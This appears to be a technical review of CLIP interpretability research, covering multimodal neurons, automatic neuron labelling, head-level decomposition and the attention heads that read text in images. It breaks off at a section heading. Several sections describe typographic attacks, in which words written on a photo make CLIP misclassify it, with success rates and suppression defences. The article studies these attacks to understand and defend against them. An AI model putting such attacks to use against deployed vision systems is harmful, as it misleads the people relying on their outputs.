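# Interpreting CLIP after the discovery of multimodal neurons: automatic labels, decomposition and sparse autoencoders

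## CLIP and the multimodal neurons found by inspection

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns text into a vector, and training pushes an image and its caption towards similar vectors. Developers have since built CLIP's image network into many other systems, including image generators and chatbots that accept pictures. In March 2021, a team at OpenAI reported that some individual neurons in the image network responded to one concept whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The team worked mostly by inspection, collecting the pictures that activated a neuron and looking for what they had in common. Later researchers have labelled CLIP's neurons automatically, measured what each part of the network adds to the output, and trained sparse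 autoencoders on it (networks that rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few learned features). It is hard to say whether these methods confirm what the first team saw, partly because the studies used different CLIP models and looked at different layers.

### Two encoders and a joint space

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Their training data were 400 million images, each with the text that accompanied it on the internet. The training task is a matching game, which OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement post, describes concretely: given an image, pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to it. The image encoder produces a vector $u$ and the text encoder a vector $v$, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two:

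$$\mathrm{score}=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the score between each image and its own caption, and lowers it between that image and the other captions in the batch. This is why the method is called contrastive. The image and caption vectors share one space, called the joint space.

Because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, it can classify images without further training. To sort photos into dogs and cats, a user runs "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" through the text encoder and gives each photo the label whose vector is more similar to the photo's. This is called zero-shot classification, and the same method works with a thousand classes. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 without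 using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP also learned to read text in images, which ordinary ImageNet models do not. It reads unevenly (88% on handwritten digits, against 99.75% for people), but well enough to strongly affect what its neurons do.

### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI built CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, and the choice between them decides which analysis methods will work.

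The older kind is a ResNet, a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern is present at each location. Each channel counts as one neuron. An ordinary ResNet finishes by averaging each channel over all locations, but CLIP's version uses an attention-pooling layer instead. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) write out this layer in full in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. It averages the final grid into one extra vector, the class token, then uses that token to set each location's weight and takes the weighted sum. Several attention heads compute such sums in parallel, each with its own weights, and their outputs add up to the image's vector in the joint space.

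The newer kind is a vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds a class token, but this one is learned and starts out the same for every image. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. The transformer's neurons are the MLP's units, taken after the non-linearity. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ maps the class token into the joint space.

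Each of these steps adds its result to the token and leaves the earlier content in place. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the image's vector $u$ as a plain sum:

$$u=P z^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P a^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P m^{l}$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting class token, $a^l$ is what attention in layer $l$ adds to it, and $m^l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds. A normalisation step, treated separately, complicates the formula slightly. The attention terms split further by head and by patch. Every term is a vector in the joint space, so a researcher can compare it with the vector for any text, just as with the vector for a whole image. A component's term in the sum is its direct effect. The component also changes what later layers receive, and that influence is included in those layers' terms.

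A ResNet cannot be decomposed in this way. Bu and Gandelsman point out that CLIP's ResNets apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after every residual addition, so an early layer's contribution does not reach the output as a separate term. Only the last convolutional layer, just before the pooling, can be decomposed cleanly. Most of the decomposition methods developed after the 2021 study need a ViT, so they cannot be applied to the ResNets it examined.

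Mean-ablation is the usual way to test whether a model needs a component, which can't be determined just from knowing what the component adds. It replaces the component's contribution with its average over many images and measures how far classification accuracy falls. The average keeps what the component contributes to every image but removes the variation that helps tell a dog from a bus, so a large drop means the image-specific part mattered. A small drop is harder to interpret because Gandelsman and colleagues ablate only direct effects, and a component that seems dispensable in this test can still affect the output substantially through later layers.

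### What "multimodal" means

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) started this line of research. It examined four CLIP models with ResNet encoders, concentrating on the final convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized model that uses a scaled-up ResNet-50.

The name "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews two decades of such recordings from the medial temporal lobes of people undergoing epilepsy surgery.

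The word "multimodal" is misleading because all the neurons in question sit in the image encoder, which receives only images. A neuron is called multimodal if it responds to a picture of the word "spider" as well as to a picture of a spider, so the second "modality" is writing inside images. CLIP's image vectors also line up with the text encoder's vectors, which could be called multimodal too, but Goh and colleagues thought this less interesting because CLIP is trained to align them. The training objective does not explicitly require the model to read text in images. This ability does not seem to depend on the contrastive objective either, since they also looked at an earlier version of the model that used a language-modelling objective instead, and its features seemed similar. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the term differently, for neurons that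 respond to both image tokens and actual text tokens.

### Looking at neurons one at a time

Goh and colleagues inspected neurons in several ways. Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. For a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words, the resulting image tends to be a muddle or to show only one of them. So they developed a faceted version, in which a small classifier trained on the network's lower layers steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They also collected the dataset images that activate each neuron most, and rendered English words as images to see which words it responds to. For a few neurons, they hand-labelled hundreds of images from across the whole range of activation, without the labeller knowing how strongly each image had activated the neuron.

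The best-known result is the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in RN50x4. It responds to photos of the character in costume, real spiders, comics, spider-themed icons and the written word "spider". The article compares it with a face detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That detector fires for photographs of faces but not significantly for drawings of faces or for text.

The team examined the Donald Trump neuron most closely. Trump is the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they checked. They labelled about 650 images for this neuron, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations related to him, including caricatures and effigies. The neuron fires more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags push its activation well below zero. Only four images in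 the labelled set concerned black and gay rights, so the team searched the web for twenty more, which gave negative activations of roughly three to six standard deviations.

Labelling images from a neuron's whole activation range can change what the neuron appears to detect. The strongest activations of one neuron, which responds most to the word "Ghana", suggest that it detects national symbols such as flags and country names. At medium activations, which are far more common, it seems to respond mostly to ethnicity. The article acknowledges that this method shows what is in the images that activate a neuron, but reveals much less about how many relevant images fail to activate it.

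Because of these looser associations, Goh and colleagues prefer to think of the neurons as something like topics. Some associations are ugly. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslims".

### How many neurons, and how much they explain

Examples like these are easy to pick by hand, so the most useful evidence in the article is a small survey of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. The researchers judged 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) to be interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and the researchers could not yet make sense of the other three (6%). They made these judgements themselves, and they assessed what activates each neuron, not what it does for the model.

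A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is an Inception v1 neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of this neuron produces whiskers and shiny car fronts, but no shared shape that might explain both. Such neurons make a network hard to trace, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships. Whether a neuron is polysemantic or just broad is partly a matter of judgment. For example, spiders and a superhero are different things, but the idea of Spider-Man connects them.

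CLIP's "conjoined neurons", as the article calls them, blur the line further. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip; another responds to actors and velociraptors. The concepts share one superficial feature, which is spelling in the first case, and the neuron also responds to the imagery associated with each concept. The article could not rule out coincidence.

To test whether the neurons are useful, the researchers fitted a sparse linear classifier for ImageNet on top of them, using about three neurons per class on average. It put the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low for an ImageNet classifier but remarkably high for one that uses so few neurons per class. The result shows that single neurons in this layer carry a lot of class information that a linear classifier can easily read, though CLIP's own zero-shot classification may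 not rely on those same neurons.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The attention pooling is roughly linear if spatial structure is ignored, so any sentence given to the text encoder can be converted into a weight on each image neuron. For "I feel bored", the main weights were on a "relaxed" neuron and a "grumpy" one; for jealousy, they were on "success" and "grumpy". The team cleaned these lists by hand, so they look somewhat better than the raw results. But the team also raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. This is direct causal evidence, though only for a handful of neurons.

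The vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. OpenAI's companion post gives a similar example for places. CLIP can often tell that a photo shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, yet the team found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not break down neatly into units like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along some direction in the space of activations, or in a more complicated shape. If so, inspecting neurons one by one would not reveal it.

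### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on an image should fool the model. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack, and it can be done with pen and paper. In one example, a classifier using RN50x4's features assigned the correct label to a photo of a chihuahua with 17.5% probability, higher than for any other class. With the word "pizza" overlaid on the photo eight times, the classifier assigned 83.7% to "pizza".

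To measure the effect they pasted text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, 74.2% of which the classifier got right beforehand. An attack succeeded if the target class became the top answer, and images that already had that answer did not count. The best attacks reached 97% while changing around 7% of the pixels. Others varied a good deal:

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
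|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The "shark" attack came from trying short class names. The other three came from inspecting neurons to see which text they respond to. OpenAI traces the piggy bank case to a finance neuron, number 1330, that fires for piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Neither "meow" nor a dollar sign names its target, so these attacks must work through association, which is decent evidence that the team's labels for those neurons were meaningful. It is weaker evidence about any single neuron, because pasted text changes the activity of many neurons at once.

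Later CLIP models still misclassify images that contain misleading words, the weakness Goh's team found. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of real photographs with such words in them, recorded 99.14% accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L-14 when the words were absent and 40.14% when they were present. Training data make a difference, since a ViT-L-14 trained on the public LAION-2B dataset scored 62.53% with the words present. The average drop across the benchmark's 99 models was 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same attack on household robots. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) opens with a cat that CLIP labels a goose because someone has written "Goose" across the picture. The paper traces the reading of such words to particular attention heads, a part of the ViT that has no counterpart in the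 convolutional layer the 2021 team studied.

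## Labelling neurons by the images that activate them

Goh and colleagues inspected neurons one at a time, which is slow in a layer with thousands of them. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label neurons automatically. CLIP compares images with a long list of words, and the word that best fits a neuron's activations becomes its label. The neurons in the main experiments belong to two other networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

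Oikarinen and Weng compare their method, CLIP-Dissect, with two others. Network Dissection, published by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, uses Broden, a dataset of images with concept labels for every pixel. It marks the image regions where a neuron is most active (the top 0.5% of its activations) and measures how well they overlap with regions labelled with concepts such as "car" or "sky". It can therefore only find concepts that someone has already outlined. MILAN, from Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2022), is a captioning model that was trained on descriptions people wrote of the images that most activate various neurons, and it generates similar descriptions for other neurons. CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of images and a list of words, without pixel labels or written descriptions.

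### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

The images are called probing images, and any collection will do. The default word list is the 20,000 most common English words. There are three steps:

1. Run every image and every word through CLIP, and store the similarity of image $i$ to word $j$ in a matrix, $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record how strongly neuron $k$ responds to each one, averaged over positions in the image. This gives a list of activations, $q_k$, with one number per image.
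3. Compare $q_k$ with each column of $P$ and give the neuron the word whose column matches best.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure the match between $q_k$ and the column. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, gave the exact label for only 15.9% of neurons whose correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron, which are the great majority.

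Their alternative looks only at the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most. It is called weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t,B)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

For the first term, CLIP classifies each image $x$ over the word list, giving the word $t$ a probability $p(t\mid x)$. Multiplying these probabilities over the images in $B$ gives $p(t\mid B)$. The second term penalizes words that fit everything. Oikarinen and Weng estimate the base rate $p(t)$ by averaging $p(t\mid B)$ over the top-image sets of all the neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

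An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a neuron has two top images, and on each of them "dog" has probability 0.4 and "animal" has 0.5. Their base rates are 0.10 and 0.40. With $\lambda=1$:

$$\text{dog: }\ln\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.10}=\ln 1.6\approx 0.47$$

$$\text{animal: }\ln\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.40}=\ln 0.625\approx -0.47$$

The chosen label is "dog", even though CLIP gives "animal" a higher probability for both images. "Animal" also fits the top images of many other neurons, so it gives little information about this one.

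WPMI needs a fixed number of top images (28 in these experiments), and there is no good reason why every neuron should have the same number. SoftWPMI replaces the hard cut-off with a probability $p(x\in B)$ that an image belongs in the set:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(t\mid B)]=\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1+p(x\in B)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\bigr)$$

Membership falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero after that. This also limits how much an odd image can lower a label's score. In plain WPMI, a single image with a probability near zero can give a good label a very low score, but in SoftWPMI an image with membership 0.97 multiplies the total by at least 0.03. SoftWPMI found the exact label for 95% of the known neurons, compared with 87% for WPMI.

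### Known answers and hidden neurons

The "known" neurons are a classifier's output neurons, each trained to fire for one class. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels with the class names using mpnet, a network that turns sentences into vectors. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average similarity of 0.53 to the true names, against 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. The word list accounts for some of this lead. CLIP-Dissect scores 0.42 with Broden's concepts instead of the 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which presents a rival method called Describe-and-Dissect, leaves CLIP-Dissect out of its version of this test on the grounds that a word list can contain the right answer, which is unfair to methods that write free descriptions.

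Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so two evaluators judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, 50 from each of five layers in both networks. They looked at the ten images that most activated each neuron and decided whether the label matched. With "maybe" counted as half, the average score was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng report as a good match for 65.5% of neurons. Scores were above 0.8 in the first layer of each network but only 0.41 in one middle layer of the ResNet-18. In a later crowdsourced study, raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5. They gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so some of the labels' score reflects lenient rating.

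The method labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took almost an hour and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Success on output neurons may not carry over to hidden ones. Training forces each output neuron to follow one named category, but a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, to a texture nobody has a word for, or to different things at different strengths. Labels for hidden neurons are also harder to check. Using only images from CIFAR-100, which has no dog or bird classes, CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed output neurons and identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The class names confirmed these labels, but a hidden neuron has no class name, so nobody could tell a correct inference like this from a mistake.

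Some labels are wrong. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably detects blue, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with a neuron for cartons, which can be labelled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. Its method pairs each top image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton, then removes from the first image's vector much of what it shares with the second.

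Labels also fit less well as activation decreases. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels usually fit the images from the top 0.1%, but many images in the other two groups were only slightly related to the labels. Goh and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their "Ghana" neuron.

### Labelling CLIP's own neurons

CLIP-Dissect would be poorly suited to finding multimodal neurons. Because CLIP recognizes written words in images, a picture of the word "spider" and a picture of a spider both have vectors close to that of the text "spider". A neuron that detects only the animal, one that detects only the word and one that detects both could therefore all get the same label.

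Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, instead used a multimodal chatbot to label neurons in CLIP itself. They labelled the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50, just before the attention pooling. Goh and colleagues had concentrated on the same position in a different CLIP model, RN50x4. The probing images were a million pictures from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. For each neuron, Hoang and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most, kept the 36 that were most alike, tiled them into one picture and asked GPT-4V what they had in common.

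MILAN, run on the same neurons for comparison, labelled 168 of the 512 simply "text". That is about a third of the sample, which fits the 2021 observation that writing matters a great deal in this layer. But "text" is a poor description of these neurons. In many of the 168 cases GPT-4V named the particular word that activates the neuron, and in others a subject, such as text from video games.

Hoang and colleagues also checked the labels with new images. For each label, a language model proposed closely related alternatives, and an image generator drew 50 pictures of the labelled concept and 50 of the alternatives. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more strongly, so chance is 0.5. Neuron 11, labelled "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise. This test is much better evidence for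 a label than another look at the top images, but it could still miss a label that is too narrow, since a neuron for American football in general would presumably score well too.

The study partly supports the 2021 findings. It shows, without a person choosing the examples, that many neurons in this layer respond to specific words or subjects. It did not test whether each neuron responds to its concept in photographs, drawings and writing alike. Keeping only the 36 most similar images also hides polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things will tend to get a label for just one.

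### Whether the labels hold up

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how to judge labels and finds fault with earlier practice, including Oikarinen and Weng's own. It starts from a made-up neuron that fires only for pets. The test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap between the two sets |
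|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only the first column, where "pet" and "animal" tie. The 65.5% figure is essentially this measure. The second column has the opposite fault, with perfect scores for "dog" and "cat", so only the overlap identifies the right label.

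The paper turns this into two sanity checks. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The last two combine the first two columns. WPMI was borderline, since its result depended on the settings. Cosine similarity passed here but failed badly inside CLIP-Dissect, where the inputs are different. The sanity checks use yes-or-no labels that are zero for most images, while CLIP assigns every image some similarity to every word.

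How much newer methods seem to improve on older ones depends on the metric. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator illustrates it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. One metric, with a maximum of 1, scores whether images generated from a label activate the neuron more than ordinary images do. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE scores 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect scores 0.87. On a ViT-B/16, the scores are 0.94 and 0.74. However, this type of metric fails the first sanity check because it favours labels that are too specific. LINE also has the higher correlation on the ResNet-50, but only about 0.08 against 0.03.

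In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) then paid people to look at images from the whole activation range and pick out those that contained the labelled concept. The researchers correlated these choices with the neuron's activations. Rating every image would have cost about $600 for each label of each neuron, so they had raters judge only 90 images per label, favouring the most informative ones, and corrected for raters' errors. The study cost $720, and they estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without these two measures. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and again none of CLIP's own.

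The correlations were low. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and two methods built on large language models averaged about 0.12. Linear Explanations, which is fitted to the whole range of activations, did best at 0.19. The labels describe a neuron's highest activations but miss most of the rest of its activity. A single-concept label with a correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the variation in a neuron's activity, though rater noise probably lowers all of these correlations.

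They also depend on which images happen to be in the probing set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with between 100 and 50,000 images. One neuron went from "merchandising" or "slogan" with the smaller sets to "signage" with the larger ones. More images should help, and the paper proves how much for several metrics. For plain accuracy, with $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate words, the measured score of every word is within

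$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 20,000 words and 95% confidence, that is 0.26 for 100 images and 0.012 for 50,000. Several other metrics need far more images when the concept is rare.

Yan and colleagues also resampled the probing images 100 times and relabelled the neurons each time. On average, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron its most common label in 66.9% of runs for ResNet-50 and 51.2% for ViT-B/16. Some of these changes may be only swaps between near-synonyms, but a single run doesn't show which labels are stable.

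### Activation and effect

Even a perfect label of this kind would describe only which images activate a neuron, not how the activation affects the network's output. Neither of the 2025 papers on evaluation covers that effect. A neuron could detect dogs perfectly while later layers give it almost no weight, and two neurons with the same label could push the output in opposite directions.

Oikarinen and Weng found some evidence that neurons' labels are related to their effects. In the final layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50, neurons joined by larger weights tend to have more similar labels, but the correlation over all two million weights is only 0.12. They also tried to guess the network's answer for an image from the label of the hidden neuron that contributed most to it. The guess was right for 10.28% of images, far above chance with 1,000 classes. For CLIP's ResNets, Bu and Gandelsman instead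 examine what the last block's neurons contribute through the attention pooling.

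## Measuring what attention heads and neurons add to the output

The image vector in CLIP's ViTs is a sum of terms, and Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention terms further, so that each comes from one head and one patch.

### Splitting the output by layer, head and patch

For head $h$ in layer $l$ and token $i$, the term is

$$c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$'s vector as it enters layer $l$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to that vector. $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to token $i$, and the shares over all tokens add up to 1. As before, $P$ maps the result into the joint space.

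Adding these terms over all patches gives a head's total contribution, and adding them over all heads and layers gives the total for a patch. Comparing each patch's total with the vector for "An image of a dog" produces a heatmap of which parts of the picture the dog score comes from. These heatmaps separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs better than six older methods did.

Most of the network adds little directly to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLPs at once in three ViTs trained on LAION-2B. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14, and the largest drop, in ViT-B/16, was 3.2 points. Ablating the direct effects of the early attention layers also made little difference, and accuracy dropped drastically only when the ablation reached the last four. So a few dozen heads make nearly all of the direct contribution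 to the output.

### Describing a head with TextSpan

ViT-L/14 has 64 heads in its last four layers. To describe them, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for a short list of texts that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output from image to image.

In an invented two-dimensional example, four images give a head the outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average is zero, so the total variance is the mean squared length, (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. TextSpan takes the dot product of the vector for each of three candidate texts with the four outputs and measures how much the results vary.

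| Text | Direction | Variance, round 1 | Direction with "red" removed | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Pink | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| Square | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

In round 1, TextSpan picks "red", which explains 4.5 of the total variance of 5. It then removes the red direction from the outputs and from the remaining texts. "Pink" came second in that round, but mostly because it overlaps with "red", and after the removal it scores only 0.18. TextSpan therefore picks "square" in round 2, and the two chosen texts together explain all the variance. Without the removal step, it would have picked "red" and "pink", which describe nearly the same thing.

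ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 candidate image descriptions. To test the texts chosen for each head, the researchers kept only the part of the head's output that lies along the directions of those texts, and mean-ablated everything else in the network. With 60 texts per head, ViT-L/14 reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.25% for the intact model. Replacing the descriptions with random directions or common English words lowered accuracy at every list length from 10 to 60. So the descriptions point along directions that the heads use. The test is weaker evidence for the head roles that people remember from the study, because those roles come from reading only the top few texts on each list.

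Some of those short lists are strikingly consistent:

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Role | Examples from its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

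The pool of candidate descriptions may have made the heads look a little more specialised than they are. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters, and a head can only get five letters on its list if the pool contains enough of them. Still, the ImageNet pictures whose head outputs best matched the top texts generally showed what those texts describe.

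Many heads have no clear role. The top five texts for head 2 in layer 20 refer to a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, may lack a fitting description in the pool, or may make sense only in combination with other heads.

### Removing heads on purpose

If a head tracks location, removing it should make CLIP rely less on where a picture was taken. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to rely on the background, so they misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers picked out the location heads by hand from the TextSpan lists and mean-ablated their direct effects. For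 comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The 25-point gain in ViT-L/14 is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. But a lucky random ablation also gained ten points in that model, so some of the gain may have little to do with location. In ViT-H/14 the gain was only six points.

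Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, returned to Waterbirds because they found reading the lists of texts by hand slow and often inconclusive. They compared the images CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right, using only images where the bird and background don't match. A head that contributes more to the wrong answers probably encodes the background, and one that contributes more to the right answers probably encodes the bird. They also found heads that encode the association between the two, which a label such as "location" would not capture. The method requires each image's background, or at least CLIP's prediction of it, but nobody has to interpret the lists.

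A broader search suggests that improvement after ablation is weak evidence about what a head does. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, one at a time. They reduced the head's attention to the image patches and then ran the rest of the network, so the test included effects on later layers. Suppressing a single head raised average recall in finding an image from its caption from 79.9% to at most 81.1%. Part of that gain may be luck, since it was the best of 144 tries on one validation set. But suppressing all the individually harmful heads together also raised recall on separate test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

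Lin and colleagues then searched for the best group of heads to suppress, typically 30–40% of them. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for finding captions from images with a ViT-H Chinese-CLIP. Ordinary CLIP gained 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet. On pictures of code, formulas and the like, a ViT-B CLIP fell from 17.1% to about 14.5%. A head that hurts performance on photographs may be useful on other kinds of images, and results on Waterbirds alone can't show whether a head is a location head or just happens to be unhelpful for birds.

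### Heads that read

The letters head in layer 22 is the most relevant to the 2021 findings, because typographic attacks depend on CLIP reading the words in a picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where this reading happens in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They pasted misleading words onto ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier on the class token at each layer to recover either the object or the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the end.

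To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell on the pasted text. In ViT-B, only a few heads scored far above average, all in the second half of the layers. The highest-scoring head, head 5 in layer 6, also attended more than usual to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags. So the head responds to text already in a photograph as well as to pasted text.

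Hufe and colleagues switched off high-scoring heads one by one, keeping each removal only if it helped against the attack, and stopped before accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point. They ended up removing at most 10.1% of a model's heads, and accuracy on attacked images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, rose by up to 22.06 points. They also adjusted the heads' attention directly. The attack weakened when they shifted attention from the image patches to the class token, and grew stronger when they shifted it back. This is better causal evidence than a single ablation because it shows that changing the attention can both weaken and strengthen the attack.

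The number of reading heads depends on the threshold used to select them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, probed each head in the last 20% of layers with random directions and measured how much the text patches contributed to the response. In ViT-H/14, a loose threshold selected 24 heads, and suppressing them raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of photographs with typographic attacks, from 53.4% to 75.9%. Suppressing the 15 heads selected by a medium threshold raised it to 76.3%, and suppressing the 4 selected by a strict threshold raised it to 66.5%. In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues classified heads using sparse features learned separately for each head, and left those between clear reading heads and clear object detectors unassigned. Suppressing the reading heads raised average RTA-100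 accuracy across five ViTs from 55.1% to 70.8%.

These searches would have missed Hufe and colleagues' top-scoring head in ViT-B, which is halfway through the network. Since both approaches restore much of the lost accuracy, information about words probably reaches the output by more than one route. The heads found in this work carry information about writing in general, but none has been shown to respond to a concept as both a picture and a word, which is what made the 2021 neurons remarkable.

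### Following neurons through later heads

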